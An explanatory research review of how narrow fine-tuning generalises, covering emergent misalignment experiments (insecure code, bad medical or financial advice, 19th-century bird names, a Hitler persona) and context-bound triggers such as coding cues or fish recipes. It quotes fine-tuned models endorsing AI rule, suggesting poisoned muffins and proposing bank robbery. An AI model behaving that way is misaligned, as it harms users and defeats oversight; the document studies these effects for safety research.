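# Does fine-tuning on narrow behavioural examples teach a general disposition or the wording of the examples, and does the optimizer decide?

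## What fine-tuning changes, and how to tell a disposition from memorised wording

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first fit the weights to a very large body of text (pretraining), then train the model further (fine-tuning) so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Even a few hundred or a few thousand examples of one behaviour can visibly change how a model answers.

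It is harder to say how far such a change generalises. A developer who trains a model on examples of admitting mistakes presumably wants it to admit mistakes in general, but the model may learn only the wording of the examples. To explain why one happens rather than the other, researchers have looked at the examples, the model, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting the weights during training.

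### Training on prompts and responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that an existing model gives to chosen responses. Each training example is a pair. In the arrangement that Cohere describes in its model report *Command A* (2025), the prompt may hold standing instructions from the developer (a system prompt), earlier turns of a conversation and the user's latest question, and the completion is the text that the model learns to produce. Only the completion counts towards the loss, the number that training pushes down. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in compact notation reads:

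$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ denotes the weights, D the set of training pairs, x a prompt, y its response, |y| the number of tokens in y, y_t the t-th token and y_{<t} the tokens before it, and p_θ is the probability that the model gives with weights θ. This quantity is called cross-entropy. A token adds about 1.2 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.3, and 0.01 if the probability is 0.99.

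From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a developer writes 1,000 conversations. In each, the assistant has supplied a Python function with a bug, and the user asks, "Is this function correct?" The target response is nearly the same every time: "No, I made an error in that function, and I should have caught it." If this response has 15 tokens and the model at first gives each a probability of 0.3, its total loss is about 18. Once training raises each probability to 0.99, the loss is about 0.15, so further training can barely reduce it.

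The sum contains no term for medical questions, train bookings or even JavaScript. Two settings of the weights that give these 1,000 responses the same probabilities have the same loss, however differently the two models would behave elsewhere. *Narrow finetuning is different*, a forum essay on experiments of this kind, uses the word underspecification for the problem: with narrow data, most of a model's behaviour never enters the loss. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions out of domain, that is, on inputs of a kind absent from training. (In-domain inputs are of the kind used in it.)

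The ambiguity has practical effects even when the training procedure stays the same. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), researchers pretrained five copies of a language model and fine-tuned each 20 times, varying only the random seed. The resulting models differed substantially in how much they relied on particular shortcuts, such as stereotypical correlations. When the data are consistent with more than one behaviour, the starting weights, the architecture, the training procedure, or chance determines which one the model learns.

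### Three things the model might have learned

Training on the 1,000 conversations may teach the model a general disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way in situations that differ from the examples in topic, wording and format. The model would then tell a user, in words that suited the case, that it had misquoted a statute or booked the wrong train.

The new behaviour may also be context-bound, meaning it appears only when some cue from training is present. For example, the model might admit its errors freely and in varied language when the conversation contains Python code, but otherwise behave as it did before fine-tuning.

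Fine-tuning may instead teach little besides memorised phrasing, so that one form of question triggers one sentence. The model would then confess to an error when asked "Is this function correct?" about a flawless function, but behave as it did before fine-tuning when asked "Anything wrong here?" Something similar occurs in deployed systems. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model had the sum right, but some feature of the question still triggered a rebuttal. Murray and colleagues trace such failures to training data that show that a behaviour should occur but rarely show where it should stop.

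These are matters of degree, and one model can show more than one of them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, discuss a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, a standard case of emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on narrow harmful examples). Its misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when researchers altered the prompts to evoke a coding context. They hypothesise that training lowers the loss both by shifting the model's overall tendencies and by adding tendencies tied to features such as code templates. On that reading, the 20% reflects a general change and much of the rest depends on the coding cue. The misbehaviour that appeared with the cue covered topics far from programming, so context-bound misbehaviour can still be broad.

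### Four tests

Four sets of prompts would greatly help to distinguish the outcomes in the invented example. Every prompt contains a real error by the assistant, and the score is the percentage of replies that admit the error.

- **Same topic and wording:** new faulty Python functions, followed by the training question.
- **New wording:** faulty Python functions again, but the user writes something like "My colleague is unhappy with line 4. Thoughts?"
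- **New topic:** the assistant has given a wrong date in a history summary or a wrong total in a budget.
- **New topic with pressure:** the same errors, with a system prompt that orders the assistant never to concede a mistake because refunds are expensive.

The scores below are invented, and only their pattern matters.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | General disposition | Context-bound (cue: Python code) | Memorised phrasing |
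|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic and wording | 30 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| New wording | 30 | 93 | 90 | 36 |
| New topic | 30 | 84 | 33 | 31 |
| New topic with pressure | 5 | 58 | 6 | 5 |

Behaviour that depends on memorised phrasing disappears when the wording changes. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used the same approach on benchmark questions, rewording them without changing their meaning and measuring the gap in accuracy. Context-bound behaviour survives rewording but disappears when the topic changes. The pressure test measures how strong a tendency is as well as how broadly it applies, so a model could fail it and still have a real but weak disposition to admit errors.

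If the training conversations all used one system prompt and the tester leaves it in place, behaviour that depends on that prompt will look like a general disposition in every test, so each test has to run both with and without it. This only helps with cues that somebody has thought of, and Dubiński and colleagues consider it unlikely that a tester who does not know the training data would guess the relevant ones.

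The other precaution is to include matching prompts in which the assistant was right, to detect false confessions. Every function in the invented training set is faulty, so the rule "always reply with this sentence" fits the data and would also score well on a test made up entirely of errors. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, built this safeguard into the training data of a real experiment that resembles the invented one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a factual question and then says, in nearly fixed words, whether the answer was true. Each question appears twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, so no constant reply could fit. The honesty carried over to long tasks in which the model had a secret objective and instructions to conceal it, so training on nearly fixed wording can teach more than the wording.

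### What the training loss leaves out

The three fine-tuned models in the table score the same on the training topic and wording, and their training losses could be identical too. Holding back 100 of the 1,000 conversations as a test set would not distinguish the models, because the held-back conversations resemble the ones used for training.

Networks can fit the same example perfectly and still respond differently to new inputs. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained small image networks to reproduce a single picture, a handwritten 7. All of them fitted the example. Convolutional networks of up to five layers learned something near the general rule and copied almost any new picture. A network of 20 layers produced the 7 whatever the input, and networks of intermediate depth did neither, behaving more like edge detectors. These networks started from random weights,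 whereas a language model has been trained on many examples of honesty and evasion before fine-tuning. But in both cases, a loss computed on the examples cannot distinguish between functions that agree on those examples.

Training loss is still informative within a single training recipe. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that as a model's loss on narrow harmful data fell, its misalignment on unrelated questions usually rose. They then varied the schedule of step sizes, looking for a run that learned the narrow task equally well with clearly less broad misalignment, and found none. In their set-up, the loss indicated how far training had progressed, but they could not have predicted from it that the training would lead to broad misbehaviour.

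The choice of optimizer might matter for the same reason. An optimizer updates the weights using the gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss. When many settings of the weights fit the data, different optimizers may arrive at different settings. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that this happens in neural networks generally, and *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports it for financial time series models whose test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

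### LoRA

Many experiments in this field use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small addition to it. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) writes the new matrix as W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a constant and B and A are thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 W has 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 32 have about 262,000 in total, or 1.6% as many.

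Schulman found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if it is applied to all the weight matrices, not just those in the attention layers. It learns less efficiently once the data exceed its capacity. But he judged supervised training by its loss, and models with equal loss could still behave differently on other kinds of input. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA often introduces "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that are unlike any in the pretrained ones, and that models with fewer of them generalised better out of domain.

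Studies that directly compare behaviour after LoRA and after full fine-tuning disagree. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to give unsafe advice and measured how steeply unsafe answers on other topics rose with unsafe answers on the training topic. The slopes for LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. But *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code produced broad misalignment with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning on the same data. That paper presents its result as an exception to the usual pattern, and the two studies differ in model and data, so neither refutes the other. A result tested only with LoRA probably holds for full fine-tuning in many cases, but it needs checking.

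### Elicitation rates and model judges

The percentages in the table are elicitation rates. For prompts from a given domain, Mukherjee and colleagues define the rate as the fraction of sampled responses that show the trained behaviour. Sampling is necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With 200 independent responses, a measured rate of 50% has a sampling margin of error of about seven percentage points either way.

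The measured rate of misalignment also depends on which responses are counted. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, include refusals when they measure dangerous content, since refusing is the right response there, but exclude them when they measure deception, because a refusal makes no claim to check against the facts. Mukherjee and colleagues discard an evaluation if a quarter or more of the responses are incoherent. A rate also means little without a baseline. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned a Llama model on two harmless but unusual datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic preferences and one about scatological themes, and still classified 5.88% and 4.52% of coherent responses, respectively, as misaligned. To provide a baseline, Domingues and colleagues train a control model on the same prompts with benign responses.

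Researchers usually have another language model, the judge, label or score each response against a written rubric. When Gupta and colleagues rescored identical responses, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted. They also criticise leading phrases in common judge prompts, such as "I am worried it might be harmful", and question sets of about 50 items or fewer.

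Raw agreement with human raters, the usual evidence for a judge's reliability, overstates how well the judge can tell replies apart. If 95% of replies admit the error, a judge that labels every reply an admission will agree with a careful human 95% of the time without detecting anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It equals (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of replies on which judge and human agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, so this judge would score zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found raw agreement 33 to 41 points above kappa on one widely used benchmark. Two of the judges gave highly repeatable verdicts but strongly favoured answers in one position, which shows that a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. This bias arises when a judge compares two answers, so it matters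 less for scoring single replies.

Adding more judges may not help either. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared 42 judges with human raters in eight languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as humans do, but agreed with the humans only 58–66% as much. Most of this gap disappeared on the one rubric with a verifiable answer. Careful checking can show that a judge is good enough for its task. For *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), human raters labelled 320 responses without knowing each one's experimental condition, and the judge's kappa against them was 0.871.

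For the invented example, a rubric with a checkable question, such as whether the reply identifies the actual bug, is therefore better than one about whether the reply seems honest, because a judge that rewards an honest tone would give full marks to the memorised sentence.

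## Experiments in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Researchers accidentally discovered the best-known case of narrow training changing a model's behaviour broadly. In 2024, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, began testing whether fine-tuned models can describe their own tendencies. That work led to the first report of the effect in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), a model trained to write insecure code rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. When the team then asked it about other subjects, it said that AIs should rule the world and suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with their husband.

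### Insecure code

The training set contained 6,000 pairs. In each, a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on these pairs and then asked it open questions, such as what it wished for. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, names GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model with public weights, as the two clear cases.

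The team also trained comparison models, two of which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes as the controls that did not show the effect.

| Requests in the training data | Responses in the training data | Broad misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding tasks | Insecure code, unlabelled | Yes |
| Ordinary coding tasks | Secure code | No |
| Insecure code for teaching or research | The same insecure code | No |
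| Harmful requests | Compliance (a "jailbroken" model) | Much less often |

The teaching data are the most direct evidence on whether the model learns wording or a disposition. Their responses are identical to those in the insecure set, and only the framing of the request differs. If the model had learned only what vulnerable code looks like, the two sets should have had the same effect, but they did not. The effect seems to depend on a user asking for ordinary help and receiving something harmful. A more mundane explanation is that a model that has just read a request for insecure code likely already assigns such code a fair probability, so training has less to change.

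The jailbroken model, which had learned to comply with harmful requests, gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than the insecure-code model, which refused to give a recipe for napalm. The effect is therefore more than a loss of refusals, a distinction that *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also draws.

### Medical, financial and sports advice

Models fine-tuned on insecure code are awkward to study because they often reply to unrelated questions with code or nonsense. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues therefore built datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) explain that GPT-4o listed subtopics, wrote harmless questions on each, and gave every question one subtly wrong answer and one correct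 answer. The wrong answers form the training set, and the correct ones serve as a baseline.

All the models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers stayed coherent. Quanta Magazine compares the 40% with the 5.9% for insecure code, but this overstates the contrast because the 5.9% comes from GPT-4o on the larger question set, while the 40% comes from open models on the eight questions. The gain in coherence is less doubtful, and it matters because an incoherent model can give alarming answers without having any consistent tendency.

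Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested a wider range of topics in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tested the resulting models on 44 prompts with a stricter judge than Betley's. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct answers produced none. When a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice proposed robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When good and bad data were mixed, a quarter of bad answers was enough to cause misalignment for health advice, but it took three quarters for code.

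Wang and colleagues also found the effect in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and a grader returns only a score, so there are no example responses to memorise. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in four fields, and as training went on it became misaligned well beyond those fields. This is some of the best evidence that the spread does not depend on copied phrases, although most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which is a different kind of training.

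The size of the effect varies enormously from model to model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets under one procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training topic. They express each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 50% to 70%, for instance, counts as 0.4. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models shifted least, but the cause is uncertain. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA adapters reached the attention projections in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so part of its shift may reflect lost competence rather than worse behaviour.

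### Bird names and other harmless data

Narrow training can also change behaviour broadly when the examples are harmless. This matters because developers train models specifically against harmful behaviour, so broad changes after training on harmful examples might only show that the earlier training was undone. In one experiment from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for three passes through 208 examples. Every prompt was "Name a bird species", and every response was a name used in the 19th century but not today. The fine-tuned model then behaved in other contexts as if it were living in that century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

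Another experiment trained a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each fact is harmless and none identifies him on its own, but the model took on a Hitler persona (a consistent pattern of behaviour that one can describe briefly) and became broadly misaligned. Training on Israeli dishes led to partisan answers about politics, and training on the former German names of Polish and Czech cities led the model to answer as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. The researchers repeated selected experiments on open models, so the results are not specific to GPT-4.1.

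Most of these experiments show only that a behaviour can appear, not that it appears at a high rate. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a judge look for a 19th-century persona under a strict rubric. To meet the rubric's condition on era, a reply must treat a year in the 1800s, or something comparable, as the speaker's own present, so a reply that sidesteps a question about the date does not meet it.

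Whether a model generalises can also depend on the random seed. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to imitate different US presidents in response to number strings that encoded each president's position in the sequence. The model extended the pattern to presidents missing from the training data with only some seeds. In those runs, accuracy on the missing presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the training data, with no corresponding jump in training loss.

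The paper's explanation of the bird experiment takes up the problem of underspecification. Let D be the training data. One hypothesis is a general 19th-century persona, and a rival is a persona that appears only when someone asks about birds. Bayes' rule gives their relative probability after training:

$$\frac{P(\text{general}\mid D)}{P(\text{birds only}\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid \text{general})}{P(D\mid \text{birds only})}\times\frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{birds only})}$$

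Both personas would name a bird in the same old-fashioned way, so the first fraction on the right is about 1, and which persona is more likely depends on the second fraction, the prior. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that this prior comes from pretraining. GPT-4.1's training data presumably included a great many texts by 19th-century speakers and none by a speaker who sounded 19th-century only when discussing birds. Training with LoRA on 208 examples also changes the model little, so it tends to use representations that already exist. They offer this explanation as speculation after the fact, and say that a general theory for predicting such effects may be difficult.

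Wang and colleagues found something like a persona already present in GPT-4o before fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, and looked for features that grew stronger after training on wrong answers. One of these features responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. When the training examples are bad medical advice, making such a persona more active lowers the training loss because it makes that advice more probable, but it also brings out the persona's other behaviours.

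### Why training might favour the general solution

A persona in the pretrained model makes a broad solution available, but a narrow one could be available too. Soligo and colleagues tried to produce a model that gives bad medical advice and otherwise behaves well. They first mixed the bad medical advice with good advice in many other fields, and this failed. They then added a penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere:

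$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on bad medical advice} + \lambda \times \text{KL divergence on other topics}$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Suppose the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the fine-tuned model gives them the same probabilities, the divergence is zero. If it gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 in one common form. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises this divergence. Training with the penalty did reach a narrow solution, so the model can learn the task without learning the general one.

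The next step was a three-part comparison of the two solutions, each expressed as the change Δ that training makes to the original weights θ₀. Let L be the loss on the medical data.

- **Efficiency** is how low L(θ₀ + Δ) falls for a change of given size, where size means the norm of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The general solution reached lower loss at smaller norms.
- **Stability** is how little the loss rises when a disturbance ε turns Δ into Δ + ε. The general solution suffered less.
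- **Significance** is how strongly a change of given size alters the model's predictions on pretraining text. The general solution altered them more.

Fine-tuning starts at the weights θ₀ and follows the slope of the loss, so it should tend to find the solution that lowers the loss most for the smallest change in the weights. On this account, a model becomes broadly misaligned because learning to give harmful answers takes a smaller change than learning to give them only about medicine, which requires the same behaviour plus an exception.

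The evidence is weak that training arrives at the general solution because it requires a smaller change to the model. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical grounding, that they have not tested them as predictors, and that they make hypotheses about pretraining without running pretraining experiments. Also, only the narrow solution had to satisfy a penalty, and keeping behaviour fixed on every other topic may itself require a larger change. A preference for small changes also depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Another optimizer could use a different measure of size, under which the general solution might not be the smaller change.

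*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict that fine-tuning on narrow data would cause broad misalignment. This suggests that the persona explanation was less obvious beforehand than it may seem in hindsight. The survey is evidence about the state of the theory and cannot by itself favour one mechanism over another.

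The argument also depends on the assumption that training on different datasets leads to the same general solution. Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction in each model's internal activity that separates misaligned from aligned answers. Directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Subtracting one model's direction from the other models' activity also realigned them.

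Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found less agreement between directions from different datasets. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions for medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. The idea of a single general solution therefore fits the advice datasets, which have similar formats, much better than it fits emergent misalignment as a whole.

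### Uneven answers

The misbehaviour varies across situations, whereas a general disposition should show up in many of them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues report average harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. Domingues and colleagues found that training on insecure code produced a misbehaviour rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, averaged over their eight models, yet shifted discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also produced a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight questions, the largest difference between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28.

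Some of the supposedly unrelated questions are also close to the training topic. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* removed every item close to finance, physical risk, medical safety, illegality or acute vulnerability from a standard set of 64, which left only 35. If a model trained on reckless investment advice recommends fraud to a user short of money, it has generalised only a little. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, argue for separating levels of generalisation when counting cases. Domingues and colleagues exclude test items from the same field as the training data. Their benign control models showed almost no shift, so the remaining effect does come from the bad responses.

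Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training prompts in the original model's internal activity. They took 822 ordinary user prompts to which a harmful answer was possible and measured how far the original model's activity on each lay from its average on the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, against −0.07 before. The −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer of the network that correlated best. The method also only ranks prompts within a model and does not predict whether a dataset will cause broad misalignment at all.

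They conclude that the model has not acquired a general evil persona. For comparison, they told models to act evil without fine-tuning them, and the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged only −0.08. But the correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models, and Olmo's was nearly the same with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65). So in at least one model, harmfulness can also fall with distance when the model is playing an evil persona.

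Unevenness rules out a simple switch from good to evil, but it is compatible with a weaker kind of disposition, a tendency that extends to new topics and is stronger in some than in others. The effect of trivial changes to a prompt is harder to reconcile with that reading. Li and colleagues appended one or a few random tokens to the eight questions, which left the meaning almost unchanged. Across 200 such variants, the average harmfulness score for a question varied by 51 to 74 points on a scale of 100, depending on the model. A wide gap between the highest and lowest of 200 scores is expected, but each score was an average over 30 responses, so sampling noise cannot account for most of the gap.

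### Copied formats and other surface features

Models trained on insecure code give answers in unrelated conversations that Zhang and colleagues describe as both more harmful and more code-like. The models can therefore copy the format of their training data and also misbehave more broadly. Wang and colleagues suggest the code-like answers are one reason the measured rate of misalignment is low, since a judge does not count stray code as misaligned.

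Li and colleagues varied only the format. In a dataset of unpopular tastes, for example, a user asks what kind of music the assistant likes, and the answer is out-of-tune recorder solos. They rewrote this exchange as a request for a Python function, answered with a function that returns the same sentence. They also recast bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice. For the same content, the code format produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the conversational one. The test questions were also conversational, so their resemblance to the conversational training data explains a large part of the effect. It doesn't explain all of it, and correct advice in a conversational format produces no misalignment.

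A surface feature of the training examples, such as their length, can distort experiments on reversing misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. About 120 examples brought its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice brought it to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw the same rapid recovery in a Qwen model that they had trained on risky financial advice. Forty safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and further training on bad advice then no longer seemed to misalign the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the team matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery vanished, and bad advice misaligned the model again. They did reproduce the original misalignment, so their result casts more doubt on the recovery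 than on the misalignment.

### Lost safety training

Narrow training may overwrite the earlier fine-tuning that made the model helpful and harmless, rather than teach it a new tendency. Giordani argues for this explanation by comparing three versions of one Qwen model: the pretrained base, the instruction-trained version, and the version fine-tuned on insecure code. He measured the probability that each gave to a harmful answer about wanting to kill dangerous humans. The instruction-trained version gave it a low probability, and the other two gave it similar, much higher probabilities. When completing "I wish I could", the instruction-trained version favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability over many words, including "control" and "erase".

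He also compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the same code paired with an educational request, and found them unrelated or opposed. He first subtracted the mean shared by the two groups, which pushes them to opposite sides of zero, so the result is better evidence that the gradients differ than that they oppose each other. Still, the request evidently changes what the model learns from the same response.

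Other work fits the idea of erosion. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes erosion geometrically, as insecure code pushing the weights to where the region of safe behaviour is narrow and easy to leave. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in one narrow field and found misalignment in other fields. Gupta and colleagues found that even harmless but odd data produced some misaligned answers, and they warn that few studies control for forgetting.

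Wang and colleagues give the most direct reply by repeating their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. Its misalignment score was 7% before fine-tuning, because of a few narrow faults. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did, so the loss of safety training can't explain its misalignment. But this version had learned to be a helpful assistant, and it may have lost that more general training.

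The controls are also evidence against erosion. A similar amount of training on secure code or correct advice leaves behaviour intact, so forgetting would have to depend on what the responses contain. The fine-tuned model doesn't simply return to the pretrained model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared the two question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3 in harmlessness on their larger question sets, so the pretrained model's scores account for roughly 9% of the variation. The bird-name model began answering as if from a specific century, which was not a reversion to earlier behaviour. Loss of earlier training probably adds to emergent misalignment in some models, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

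### The same examples in the prompt

Language models can also pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, but reading a few bad answers often isn't enough to make a model misaligned. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time when eight pieces of harmful advice were presented as documents for it to consult. This suggests that fine-tuning does something to a model that exposure to the same content does not. What the examples imply about the assistant's character therefore seems to be an incomplete explanation, since reading them should convey the same implication.

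However, the same study found that misalignment rose by 30 points for financial advice and 32 for sports when the eight answers appeared as the assistant's own earlier responses, with an open slot for the next one. The misalignment extended to questions about wishes, philosophy and creative writing. The crucial cue was an invitation to continue. A plain log of the assistant's replies gave a misalignment rate of 3.9%, which rose to 52.3% when the prompt asked the model to carry on in the same manner. With that request, the rate was 68% even for the documents.

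A model can read a bad answer in a prompt without continuing in its manner, but supervised fine-tuning reduces the loss only by making the model itself more likely to produce the bad answer. The failure of documents in a prompt is therefore weak evidence against a learned disposition. The differences between models are harder to dismiss. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed an 11-point gap for finance, while several of the other models in the study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed none.

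## Experiments in which behaviour stays tied to wording or context

In the original insecure-code experiment, models trained to write the same insecure code for teaching or research did not seem to become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this test on seven GPT-4.1 models, each trained with a different random seed. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. The researchers then wrapped each question in a note about preparing class materials, which ended, like the training prompts, with "This is for legitimate purposes only." Misaligned answers rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same wrapper. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. So at least in GPT-4.1, the teaching framing had not fully prevented broad misalignment, and what remained depended on that framing.

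### How a repeated feature becomes a condition

Suppose the developer in the invented example puts the system prompt "You are a senior Python reviewer" before all 1,000 conversations. A model that admits errors everywhere can then have the same training loss as one that admits them only after this prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call the second outcome conditionalization. They define a behaviour as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is substantially stronger with that pattern than across a diverse set of prompts without it.

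The behaviour can become tied to any feature that the examples share, including a stock phrase or an output format. Riché and Warncke add that even the special markers around a system prompt can have this effect. A developer who trains with many different system prompts and tests with none may therefore still underestimate what the model has learned.

Murray and colleagues found a behaviour tied to question format in Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. In about 250 of the training examples, the response rejects a false premise, such as the one in "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The trained model also rejects true premises in the same format. For example, it denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The researchers retrained the model with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true inventions and correct answers. Both changes made it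 deny fewer true premises, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Retraining on changed data gives causal evidence that the original examples produced the fault.

Format alone can also change how a model answers. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets contains far more LaTeX, a typesetting notation, than the others, and most of its responses use a Python algebra package. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to ordinary problems, Tülu 3 used the package 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it cannot run the package and sometimes invents the output. They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction tasks, which ask for answers such as "YES". The model's answers became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which has different training data, changed little, so the new style had not simply made the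 questions harder.

### Narrow cues and broad behaviour

Context-bound behaviour can be broad, unlike verbatim recall. When the cue is present, the model may give answers that are not in the training data, on topics the data do not cover.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes, in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The rate was zero when a user wanted to make quick money and 4.3% when the user wanted to make it in the maritime industry. These rates are low, but reciting a memorised recipe would not answer either question.

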